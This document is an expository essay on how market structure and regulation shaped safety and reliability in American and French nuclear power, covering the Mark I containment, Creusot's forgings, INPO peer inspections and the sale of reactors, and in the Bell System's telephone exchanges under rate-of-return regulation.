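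According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 23 of the 35 boiling-water reactors running in the United States in 2011 had Mark I containments. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) acknowledged "relatively high probabilities" that the Mark I and its successor, the Mark II, would fail if a core melted. The agency required vents that would keep working in such an accident, but did not require filters to clean what they released. All 17 sites covered by the order had complied by June 2019, almost 47 years after Hanauer's memo. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear still considered the vents deficient and asked the NRC to suspend the licences of the 19 Mark I reactors then operating (*Nuclear regulator puts public in danger*, 2020).

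### Too much carbon in the steel

Liquid steel can hold more carbon than solid steel. As an ingot freezes from the outside in, carbon collects in the remaining liquid, so the upper middle of the ingot, which freezes last, contains the most. The effect is stronger in bigger ingots. Forges normally cut off the top and discard it, but if they remove too little, a carbon-rich patch remains in the finished part. Rings are less vulnerable than domes because the forge punches out the middle of the ingot to make a ring but keeps it in a dome.

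Extra carbon makes steel harder but less tough, so cracks spread through it more easily, especially when cold water suddenly chills hot metal. Reactor designs include no backup for a burst vessel, so the safety case depends on the steel being tough enough not to burst.

Creusot Forge in Burgundy made the top and bottom domes of the Flamanville reactor's vessel in 2006 and 2007 (World Nuclear News, *Material testing continues on French steam generators*). The forge's owner, the reactor vendor Areva (whose reactor business is now Framatome), did not discover the excess carbon in the steel until late 2014, when it tested a similar dome. The steel had about 0.30% carbon in places, against a limit of 0.22%. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, eventually let EDF use the vessel but required it to replace the lid because inspectors could not check it well enough in service.

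ASN also told EDF to look for similar parts in its other reactors. EDF found them at the bottom of steam generators, the heat exchangers that take heat from the main cooling circuit. ASN's *EDF reactor steam generators in service could contain an anomaly* (2016) put the number of reactors with these parts at 18, which ASN later revised to 17. Some of the parts came from Creusot and others from an unrelated supplier, Japan Casting and Forging Corporation (JCFC). In October 2016 ASN ordered EDF to inspect five more reactors, on top of seven where checks were complete or under way. At one point that autumn, 20 of France's 58 reactors were offline, according to POWER's *17 U.S. Nuclear Units Have Components Forged at Site Under Investigation*.

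EDF finished the inspections in early 2017, and ASN accepted that the reactors could keep running. NS Energy reported that Japan's regulator had also told operators to check their large forgings. The operators found their JCFC parts "sufficiently strong", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### The falsified records at Creusot

The carbon problem led ASN to ask how well the forge had been checking its own work. Areva's first review went back only to 2010, and ASN called it "relatively superficial", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

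ASN made Areva review its earlier production. According to ASN, the company reported in April 2016 that it had found irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, around 50 of which seemed to be in use in French plants. Staff had altered or left out test results and manufacturing details, or recorded inconsistent figures.

Areva then began reviewing 6,000 files, and the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation that December, the journalist Geert De Clercq reported. The first checks, in 2016, found 89 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors, and ASN asked EDF to extend the review to the files for every part forged at the plant, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017).

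Most of these seem to have been harmless. EDF judged that 79 of the first 80 had no effect on safety, and ASN did its own review before letting each reactor restart. The other concerned a steam generator at Fessenheim 2, a reactor that stood idle for almost two years before ASN cleared it. At least 17 American reactors also had parts from Creusot, but the NRC saw no safety risk.

False records are dangerous even when the parts turn out to be sound. Engineers can't cut up a reactor vessel to check its steel, so they rely on the forge's paperwork. EDF had to recheck decades-old parts because it could not trust Creusot's records. Pratt & Whitney, by contrast, could limit its engine recall because it trusted its records of which powder went into which disk.

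### Was scarcity to blame?

The Three Mile Island and Mark I failures began when four American vendors were competing for orders. A utility that disliked General Electric's containment could buy a pressurised water reactor with a large ordinary one, and many did. But the market was still concentrated. Of the 104 American reactors running in 2011, Westinghouse had supplied 48, General Electric 35, Combustion Engineering 14 and B&W seven, which gives an HHI of about 3,500, almost twice the level at which American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated. These cases show that competition among four vendors did not prevent such failures, but they do not show whether competition among twenty would have.

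Hendrie's memo is the best evidence that concentration itself did harm. He was reluctant to reject a type of containment that the two biggest vendors both used, because he feared that doing so would threaten the whole industry. If there had been many small vendors, rejecting one company's design would have threatened much less of the industry. However, he also worried about plants that already had licences, and a regulator would face that problem with any popular design.

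A shortage of orders cannot explain the Mark I decision, since American utilities were ordering reactors rapidly in 1972. It better explains how the excess carbon in the reactor domes went undetected. The surest way to check the middle of a forging is to destroy it. A factory that makes a thousand identical parts loses only 0.1% of its output by destroying one, but a forge making two domes for one reactor would lose half. Creusot's irregular records are harder to blame on a shortage of orders, because they go back to 1965, before the great wave of reactor orders.

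Weak oversight played a part in each case. The NRC knew of problems at Davis-Besse, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, knew about the Mark I's weaknesses, and in France neither the customer nor the regulator noticed decades of irregular files. Having more vendors would not have fixed this and might have stretched the inspectors further.

Having few suppliers matters more for how many reactors a fault can affect. Carbon-rich parts from two forges affected almost a third of France's reactors, across two series that differ in size and age. Japan Steel Works has made about 130 of the reactor vessels in use worldwide, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders*. Roughly 440 reactors are in operation, so a similar mistake at the company could affect nearly 30% of them, whichever vendors designed them.

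## Reactor operators policing one another, and mergers among them

Reactors had far more buyers than sellers in the United States. The economist Paul Joskow counted more than forty utilities in 1982 with nuclear plants running or under construction. Forty equal firms would have an HHI of 250, compared with about 3,500 for the vendors. Yet by the end of 1979 it was the utilities that had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

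### Why one accident threatens every operator

The Three Mile Island accident happened to one company, General Public Utilities, but the NRC stopped issuing operating licences to any company for almost a year and then required costly changes at plants across the country. An airline can sell an aircraft type it no longer trusts, but a utility cannot move a reactor or use it for anything else. An accident can even affect operators in another country, as when the one at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to close its own reactors (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

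American operators also insure each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents, each buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if the claims exceed it. The commentator Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and believes it drove the utilities to create INPO. It seems doubtful that this was the main reason, because in 1979 a utility could owe at most $5 million per reactor, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. The maximum contribution has since risen to roughly $166 million per reactor, so the pact matters more now.

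Sharing the cost of accidents can also weaken each company's incentive to prevent them. If 70 reactors contribute equally, a utility that reduces the pool's expected claims by $70 million saves itself only $1 million. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, concluded that plants would be safer if premiums depended on each reactor's risk. Setting such premiums would first require someone to assess which reactors are risky.

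INPO's leaders later told the NRC that by April and May 1979 many people in the industry had seen the need for "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". That was months before the President's Commission on the accident reported. The utilities chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, to run INPO.

### How INPO inspects and ranks plants

About every two years, a team of around twenty people spends two weeks at each plant. Some are INPO staff and others work at other utilities' reactors. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance jobs and interview everyone from mechanics to managers. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that this is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

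The team then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but its president has shown the utilities' chief executives every named plant's rating at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant was rated poorly therefore had to face the people whose businesses it was endangering. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees calls this kind of system "communitarian regulation". He based the book on more than a hundred interviews and judged INPO a surprising success.

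INPO also collects reports of incidents, picks out the important ones and tells its members what to change, and its inspectors later check that they have made the changes. Nobody did this job before 1979, so a warning about a valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Aviation's data-sharing schemes also spread warnings, but they do not rank airlines in front of their competitors.

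Pressure from insurers and the NRC backs up INPO's ratings. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible for a plant outside INPO to get insurance. The NRC can close a plant, and it also relies on INPO to oversee much of the industry's training.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried much more weight once the reactors were earning nothing. INPO's president sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had announced his early retirement.

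### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors averaged about seven automatic emergency shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, counted 831 such shutdowns at 103 reactors from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year, about 90% below the 1980 rate.

INPO set its members targets for reducing these shutdowns, so it probably deserves some of the credit. Camacho reports that MIT researchers modelled its effect in 1998 and found that it had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased output. But the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and Davis and Wolfram cite earlier work linking the decline to the agency's efforts. They also note that reactors around the world produced steadily more electricity through the 1980s and 1990s, as staff learned to run them and engineers fixed early faults.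 INPO covered every American plant from the start, so researchers can't compare its members with American plants outside it.

The United States has had no core damage accident since 1979, a record that supporters of INPO often cite, but it is weaker evidence for INPO's effectiveness than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. At the worldwide rate of about one such accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the expected number is 0.67, and a country with average reactors would have about a 51% chance of having none.

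Outsiders also cannot easily check INPO's work, because its reports are secret. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for copies that INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. Secrecy makes people more willing to admit mistakes, as it does in aviation, but NASA publishes pilots' reports with the names removed. INPO's ratings stay secret, so nobody outside the nuclear industry can test whether a poor one predicts trouble. INPO's board is not independent either. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, it consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of the utilities INPO inspects.

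### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

INPO's worst known failure was at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers there found a cavity about six inches deep that acid in leaking coolant had made in the reactor-vessel head. The lining beneath the cavity was less than half an inch thick.

The corrosion had been under way for at least four years, long enough for INPO to have inspected the plant about twice. Rust and boric acid had visibly collected on the head, and from 1999 staff had to keep replacing clogged filters in a radiation monitor, sometimes every other day. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, treated these signs of corrosion as separate nuisances and did not clean the head well enough to inspect it properly.

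The NRC missed the signs too, and had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year to inspect the sleeves in the head. FirstEnergy objected, and the agency let the plant run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

Davis-Besse also shows why the fall in emergency shutdowns is an incomplete measure of safety. A hole can grow in a reactor head for years without causing an emergency shutdown. Mutual inspection can miss such problems too, since visitors from other plants may share their hosts' assumptions. Most of the industry thought, for example, that boric acid on a hot reactor head would dry out and do little damage.

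INPO and an industry group responded with *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which set out how managers and staff should behave. FirstEnergy kept the plant shut for two years and spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity, far more than it would have cost to shut it down six weeks earlier.

### The world association before Fukushima

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the world's operators set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its job was much harder than INPO's because its members worked under different governments and regulators and had no common insurer to charge them more after a bad review.

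WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary, but did not require members to accept reviews until 2006, according to the encyclopedia entry *World Association of Nuclear Operators*. By 2010 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant at least once. The reviews focused on how well staff ran a plant, not on whether its design could survive a disaster.

Fukushima's most important weaknesses were a sea wall that was too low and emergency power equipment that the tsunami could flood. Even a perfect review of the operators' daily work might have missed both. World Nuclear News reported in *Moves to strengthen WANO* that WANO's members voted unanimously for reforms in October 2011. The table combines details from Kearney's *WANO expands scope of activities* (2011) and from Nuclear Engineering International.

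| | Before Fukushima | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| What WANO covered | Mainly day-to-day operation | Also design upgrades, emergency preparedness and managing severe accidents |
| Peer reviews | Compulsory from 2006 | Every four years, with follow-up visits in between |
| Staff | 170 in 2011 | Nearly 400 planned |

WANO's members also agreed to sanctions for companies that did not comply. WANO still cannot close a reactor, so an operator determined not to comply has more to fear from its own government than from its peers.

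### A closed group instead of a small one

The nuclear industry does not fit well with the usual expectation that small groups police themselves more easily than large ones. Economists reason that each member of a small group gets a bigger share of the benefit and can see what the others are doing. Yet four vendors failed to share warnings about stuck valves, while dozens of utilities later agreed to let rivals' engineers into their control rooms.

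The accident explains much of the difference. An accident would have hurt all the utilities just as badly before 1979, but they did not police one another until they had seen one happen. They also could not abandon their reactors cheaply, and hardly any new companies joined them in the following decades, so a utility that ignored INPO would meet the same chief executives every year. And most had a monopoly in their own territory, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant.

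About half of American reactors began selling electricity in competitive markets after 1998, yet their owners stayed in INPO, the body through which operators police one another. They compete on price, but an accident at a competitor's plant would still endanger their own.

New companies may be a bigger problem. Camacho reported in April 2026 that nine were taking part in a US government programme to get advanced reactors running quickly, and that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit and that INPO's methods would need adapting for small reactors. The second point is fair, since INPO developed its methods for large, conventional plants. But most of the newcomers have never built a reactor and have much less to lose from an accident than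 a company that owns twenty reactors.

INPO's staff still see the industry's companies as sharing a fate. Its strategy chief, Jeff Place, warned that the whole industry would be at risk if newcomers did not join INPO, and said it was in talks with most of the leading ones. The NRC plans to cut back its inspections, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO would be less effective with a weaker regulator behind it.

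### Selling reactors to competitive companies

Until the late 1990s, states generally paid for nuclear power through rate-of-return regulation, which lets a monopoly recover its costs and earn a set percentage on its invested capital. A utility whose reactor broke down could buy or generate electricity elsewhere and usually pass the cost on to its customers. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 US reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices.

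Those companies lost money whenever a reactor stopped. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical plant with two reactors earns $120,000 an hour, and since fuel is cheap, most of that is profit. This could make owners maintain their equipment better, because a fault that threatens safety often stops production too. It could also tempt them to cut staff or put off an inspection. Employment fell by 18% at six sold plants with available figures, compared with 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept.

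The sales created a natural experiment because only some states required or encouraged them. Economists can compare the change at sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. If emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sale would be (0.5 − 1.0) − (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.2 a year. This method removes the effects of national trends and of any lasting differences between the two groups, but it assumes that shutdowns would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales.

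Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used this method and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. Hausman reports that they had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious NRC enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. The individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

In a similar result from Davis and Wolfram's draft, automatic emergency shutdowns fell by about 30% relative to other reactors after a reactor was sold, or roughly one fewer every four or five years. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eleven. The estimate makes an increase of more than 5% unlikely.

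Later work weakened the case that safety had improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a comment the same year. Lei and Tsai tested only one of her measures, though an important one, and a result that depends on two years of data is fragile. The studies are fairly good evidence that the sales did not make everyday safety much worse, but only weak evidence that they made it better.

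None of this is strong evidence about the risk of a meltdown. By the end of 2009, the sold reactors had run for fewer than 400 reactor-years under their new owners. By the rule of three, having no core damage accidents in that time is compatible with a rate of about one every 130 reactor-years.

### Mergers or the profit motive?

The sales also concentrated the industry. In the mid-1990s the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three others, but by 2009 it ran more than six. The three largest companies, Entergy, Exelon and NextEra, had about a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

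A company with many reactors can keep its own specialists for jobs such as refuelling, which a single reactor needs only about every eighteen months. It can also move good managers and methods from plant to plant. But a merger alone may not bring these benefits. FirstEnergy, formed by a merger in 1997, owned several reactors while the hole at Davis-Besse was growing. In 2004 the head of its nuclear business said he had inherited separate plants "each pretty much doing their own thing".

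Davis and Wolfram (2012) tried to measure how much mergers and sales had each contributed to output. Using more than 36,000 monthly observations covering all 103 reactors back to 1970, they found that output rose by about 10% of capacity at sold reactors relative to the others, mainly because shutdowns were shorter. Two facts helped them separate the effects of mergers from those of sales: some utilities merged without selling their reactors to competitive companies, and Entergy ran competitive reactors in the north while keeping five regulated ones in the south.

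In the draft's estimates, a sale raised a reactor's output by about eight percentage points, holding constant the number of reactors per company. Each additional reactor run by the same company raised output by 0.48 points, so going from three other reactors to six would add only about 1.4 points (3 × 0.48), although a company with sixteen others would gain nearly eight. Across all reactors, the estimated effect of mergers was too imprecise to rule out zero, but it was larger and clearer among reactors that utilities never sold. Davis and Wolfram concluded that the change in incentives explained most of the improvement and that mergers explained little.

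There are two main reasons for caution. First, sales and mergers often happened together, as at Exelon, which formed through a merger in 2000 and moved its reactors out of price regulation in 2001. Second, the sold reactors had performed unusually badly just before their sale, so some recovery was likely under any owner. Seven of the ten American reactors that were shut for a year or more in 1996–98 were later sold. Leaving out those long shutdowns reduced the estimated gain, but it remained large. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the rise in output with more years of data. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the analysis to other countries and found that the effects varied widely.

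Davis and Wolfram separated the effect of mergers from the effect of the profit motive only for output. Their estimate for emergency shutdowns compares sold reactors with unsold ones, so it includes any benefit of belonging to a bigger company. Mergers may therefore have made reactors safer, or slightly less safe, without showing up in these results.

Hausman argues that owners maintained their reactors well partly because they expected years of earnings from them, and that a strong regulator could shut a plant it considered unsafe. She warns that an owner expecting to close a reactor might skip repairs. Cheap natural gas soon made this a real concern. Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Vermont Yankee, which both sold power competitively, closed in 2013 and 2014 because they were losing money.

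## How the Bell System's regulated monopoly paid for reliability

The reactors that closed in Wisconsin and Vermont had lost the protection of rate-of-return regulation, which American telephone companies kept for most of the twentieth century. The largest, AT&T's Bell System, became known for equipment that rarely failed, and this form of regulation may be one reason.

AT&T coordinated the system and ran the long-distance lines. It also controlled Western Electric, which made the equipment; Bell Laboratories, which did the research; and 22 regional companies, which provided local service. *Bancroft Gherardi and the Monopoly Bell System* (Russell, 2012) describes the bargain with the public as steady profits in return for reliable, high-quality service.

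After Bell's patents expired in 1894, independent companies built their own lines to compete with AT&T's Bell System, often in the same towns, and customers of one system could not call customers of the other. In 1907 AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, responded with the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service", which became the company's case for a regulated monopoly. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, argues that the monopoly later got credit for a nationwide network that competition had created. The monopoly has a better claim to credit for the network's reliability, because Bell did much of its quality engineering after the competition had faded.

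### Quality control in the factory

Miranti's *Corporate Learning and Quality Control at the Bell System, 1877–1929* (2005) traces how Bell moved from inspecting parts to using probability theory, a method that became known as statistical quality control. Bell could not afford to test every relay and length of cable thoroughly, so its engineers worked out how much they could learn from a sample.

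Harold Dodge studied how many items inspectors should sample from a batch. By the rule of three, a sample of 60 with no faulty items is good evidence that less than about 5% of the batch is faulty.

Walter Shewhart worked on distinguishing ordinary variation from signs of trouble. If 2% of relays are normally faulty, samples of 100 will contain two faulty ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Shewhart set his limit at three standard deviations above the average, so the limit in this example is just over six. Engineers would look for a cause when a sample had seven or more faulty relays, and would otherwise leave the machines alone.

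Regulation may have encouraged this work, though not through the rate of return. Miranti, in *From Product Inspection to Statistical Quality Control*, dates the change to about 1913, when regulation and technical limits stopped Bell from expanding as it had before. Managers then looked for growth inside the system by automating it, improving the sound of calls and making the equipment more reliable.

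### Two hours in forty years

Bell opened its first commercial electronic exchange, the No. 1 Electronic Switching System (No. 1 ESS), at Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965, according to Bell Laboratories Record (1965). *No. 1 Electronic Switching*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal (1964), gives the reliability targets as no more than two hours out of service in an exchange's 40-year life and no more than 0.02% of calls mishandled.

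The exchange could be down for no more than about two hours in forty years, or three minutes a year. It therefore had to work 99.9994% of the time.

The engineers chose the target to match the electromechanical exchanges that customers already had, but the new design made that target harder to reach. An older exchange had several control units, and losing one only reduced the number of calls the exchange could handle. The No. 1 ESS ran everything through one fast central processor, whose failure would shut down the whole exchange. Bell therefore installed two of every essential unit.

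The most complicated unit, the central control, had about 45,000 diodes, 13,500 transistors and 225,000 soldered joints. Bell's engineers allowed it roughly one of the two hours of downtime. From component failure rates, they expected it to run for between 360 and 1,800 hours before breaking down, and they assumed that a repair would take two hours. A unit that runs for *M* hours between failures is then down for a fraction 2/(*M* + 2) of the time. If two units fail independently, both are down at once for the square of that fraction of the time.

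| Average time between failures | Downtime in 40 years with one central control | With two |
|---|---|---|
| 360 hours | 1,940 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,200 hours | 580 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,800 hours | 390 hours | 26 minutes |

A central control that broke down every 50 days could therefore meet the target, as long as mechanics repaired it quickly and it had a duplicate. The two ran in step, and circuits compared their results during every cycle of 5.5 millionths of a second. If the results differed, a program identified the faulty control and took it out of service.

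Bell prepared a dictionary of faults to speed up repairs. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) reports that engineers put more than 50,000 known faults into the central control of a trial exchange at Morris, Illinois, and recorded how its diagnostic program responded to each. A mechanic could then look up test results to find which few circuit boards to replace.

### What actually stopped the exchanges

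By 1978 more than 1,000 of these exchanges served over 15 million subscribers. If a thousand exchanges each met the target, they would total 50 hours of downtime a year. Unlike reactor operators, Bell could therefore check its performance from a few years of records.

The first exchanges failed often. Toy attributes this to hardware and software faults that were discovered only in service, and to maintenance staff who were new to the machines. The outage rate fell over the next decade as Bell corrected the designs and its staff gained experience. *No. 4 ESS* (1981) describes a similar improvement in a later long-distance exchange, of which Bell had installed 51.

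Toy also gives the causes of the downtime attributed to the processor. Hardware accounted for 20% and software for 15%. Another 35% came from failures of recovery, in which the system did not notice a fault or could not assemble a working combination of units that avoided it. The remaining 30% came from human error, such as pulling a circuit board out of the working processor while trying to repair the spare.

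The calculation in the table covers only independent hardware failures, so it leaves out most of what went wrong. If hardware alone had used up the processor's whole allowance, the total would have been five times the allowance. A second processor also does little against a mistake in the program both processors run, just as a second engine does little against a defect both engines share.

### Why backup equipment was profitable

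A regulator using the rate-of-return method starts from the revenue that the company needs:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base).

The rate base is the capital invested in the business, minus what the company has already written off. The regulator then approves prices it expects to bring in the required revenue, as an article on FindLaw explains.

Suppose the allowed return is 8% and the company can raise money at 6%. If it installs $10 million of backup equipment, its customers pay for the depreciation plus $800,000 a year in allowed return. Lenders and shareholders require $600,000 of that return, so the company gains $200,000 a year. If the company spends the same money on repair crews, it can at best recover the cost.

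Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what this does to a company's choices and applied the result to the American telephone and telegraph industry. Let *R* be revenue, *K* capital, *L* labour, *w* the wage, *r* the cost of capital and *s* the allowed return. The company wants to maximise its profit,

*R* − *wL* − *rK*,

but the regulator requires that

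(*R* − *wL*)/*K* ≤ *s*.

If the limit binds, *R* − *wL* equals *sK* and the profit is (*s* − *r*)*K*. The company can then increase its profit only by using more capital. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which measures how tightly the limit binds and lies between 0 and 1, gives two conditions. The company hires workers until the last one brings in just enough revenue to cover the wage, as an unregulated company would. But it keeps adding capital until the last dollar of it earns only

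*r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ).

The company will buy equipment that earns less than its cost of capital, *r*, whenever its allowed return, *s*, is higher than *r*. With *s* at 8%, *r* at 6% and λ at 0.5, it will buy equipment that earns 4%.

The waste comes from choosing equipment when something cheaper would do the same job. For example, a company might be able to achieve the same reliability with either $10 million of backup equipment that lasts 20 years or extra repair crews for $1 million a year. The equipment costs $1.1 million a year, with $500,000 in depreciation and $600,000 for the capital. The crews are cheaper, but the company makes more money from the equipment.

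Lowering the allowed return toward the cost of capital makes this distortion worse, according to the lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect*. In the model, the company adds capital until its actual return falls to the allowed rate, so it adds more when that rate is lower. If the allowed rate equals the cost of capital, the company has no reason to keep costs down at all. The notes also describe "gold plating", in which a company buys equipment of little or no use because it enlarges the rate base.

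In practice, regulators can refuse to count wasteful investments when they set prices. They also take months or years to change prices, and a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. The California Public Utilities Commission later wrote that between price reviews, a telephone company in the state profited from cutting what it spent on service. The company could expect to earn a return on better equipment, but hiring more staff to improve service "carried only risk and no reward" until the next review.

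### When the incentive improves service

Michael Spence showed in 1975 that this bias towards capital can benefit customers. An unregulated monopoly tends to choose its quality to suit the customers it might gain or lose, not those who would stay anyway. Berg and Lynch, in *The measurement and encouragement of telephone service quality*, give the example of a faster dial tone. Existing customers like it, but it persuades few other people to get a telephone, so a monopoly has little reason to pay for it. Rate-of-return regulation encourages the company to improve quality when that takes capital, but it can make poor service worse when the improvement takes labour.

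Much of what made Bell's exchanges reliable, including the second processor, the checking circuits and the long-lived components, required capital. Repairing lines, installing telephones and answering calls to the operator required labour. Spence's argument therefore implies that Bell would be better at building exchanges than at serving its customers.

This is difficult to test on AT&T. Berg and Lynch point out that a 1979 study of the company's service quality and allowed return, by the economist B. Branch, counted spending on modern equipment as better service and did not measure quality separately. Branch therefore assumed that the spending improved service, but Averch and Johnson's theory predicts extra spending on equipment whether or not customers benefit.

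There is somewhat better evidence that regulated companies use too much capital. *Comportement de l'entreprise réglementée* (Mirucki, 1980) reports 13 statistical tests on one regulated company. Eleven rejected the hypothesis that the company minimized its costs, and every result pointed to a preference for capital, but the results varied a great deal with the period examined. The lecture notes on the theory describe the wider evidence as broadly favourable, though it is hard to compare different kinds of plant.

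Bell's designs give mixed evidence on whether it overspent on reliability. Toy writes that reliability came first in the No. 1 ESS processor and cost second, which sounds like gold plating. But the processor was a small part of the cost of an exchange, so even a company in a competitive market might have bought a second one. The engineers also used relays where these were cheaper than electronics. When they designed the processor's successor in the 1970s, they stopped duplicating every program memory and provided two spares for up to 20 units. A company that wanted only to enlarge its rate base would have kept buying a spare for each unit.

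Customers also could not show whether they thought the reliability was worth the price. Businesses sending data needed clearer lines than households did, but Bell sold both much the same basic service. Some households might have preferred a cheaper telephone that failed more often, but no company could offer them one.

### The New York breakdown

In 1969 the advertising agency Benton & Bowles bought a full-page ad in the New York Times listing 801 employees whom callers had been unable to reach. The agency had moved to offices served by the PLaza 8 exchange, the first of three fully computerised exchanges in the city. For five weeks, according to Time, callers heard static, endless busy signals, fading voices or nothing at all. One major advertiser that was choosing a new agency could not get through for nearly two days.

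The PLaza 8 exchange in New York had not necessarily missed Bell's downtime target, because an overloaded exchange still counts as working. It was among the most overloaded in the city, and Benton & Bowles alone made 10,000 calls a day. Two others, which served Wall Street brokers, were overloaded by a boom in share trading.

Telephone service gets worse quickly once traffic exceeds what the engineers planned for. By the standard Erlang formula, a group of 100 circuits that blocks 1% of calls will block about 8% if traffic grows by a fifth. In practice the result is worse, because people who get a busy signal dial again.

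New York Telephone, Bell's local company, had expected the economy to slow in 1968 and held down maintenance and investment. Business boomed instead, and the company also had a strike. It then began a crash programme, raising annual maintenance spending from $293 million to $343 million and installing 33,000 telephones a month, up from 20,000 in 1967. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* also blames unforeseen demand and reduced maintenance.

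Spence's argument explains part of this. Maintenance takes labour, and a company that skimped on it could keep the savings until its next price review. But New York Telephone also held back investment, the opposite of what Averch and Johnson's theory predicts. Their model assumes the company knows how much service customers will want. A company that expects little growth has less reason to build new exchanges, because a regulator may refuse to let it earn a return on idle ones.

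Rising interest rates may have made the company more cautious, though they are probably not the main explanation for New York, since most of the rise came after the company had made its cuts. The yield on the safest American corporate bonds rose from about 5.5% in 1967 to 8% in 1970, while regulators were holding down AT&T's profits. In July 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate calls, lowered the company's allowed return and cut its long-distance charges by $120 million, according to EBSCO's *AT&T Is Ordered to Reduce Charges*. A company loses money on new investment if borrowing costs more than the allowed return. With an allowed return of 8% and a borrowing cost of 9%, $10 million of new equipment would lose $100,000 a year. In November 1970 AT&T asked the FCC for higher charges to raise its return on interstate business to 9.5%.

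Regulators in Massachusetts and New York responded differently to poor service from their states' Bell companies. The Massachusetts commission postponed an 11% price rise. In New York, where New York Telephone had asked for an extra $175 million a year in March 1969, the commission allowed $136 million the following February and reduced that to $105 million in July, according to a court case summarised by Leagle. New York City's commissioner of consumer affairs had wanted a price cut and a $100 million refund instead.

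The company needed money to expand its exchanges, so withholding a price rise might have prolonged the trouble, but granting one looks like rewarding failure. A regulator faces the same difficulty with any irreplaceable supplier. Benton & Bowles could only complain, because no other company could connect its telephones. The breakdown was an exception, and Time still considered American telephone service excellent by the standards of most other countries.

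### Keeping other companies' equipment off the network

AT&T also used reliability as an argument against competitors. Its terms of service banned "foreign attachments", meaning any equipment the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the quality of a call unless it controlled everything from one telephone to the other.

The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a conversation. AT&T objected that it muffled the speaker's voice for the person at the other end, and in 1955 the FCC agreed. A federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year. The judges noted that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without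 being publicly detrimental".

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, a device that let people in the field talk by radio to someone on an ordinary telephone line. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, which passed the sound between the telephone and the radio without an electrical connection. AT&T told customers that the device broke the rules. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the network and struck down the ban, though it let AT&T set reasonable standards to prevent real harm.

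AT&T then allowed customers to connect their own equipment electrically, but only through a protective device that they had to rent from the telephone company. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1970 that badly designed equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line and injure repair workers. Signals that were too strong could also leak into other people's calls. But the panel thought that technical standards with certification could prevent these harms just as well as AT&T's devices.

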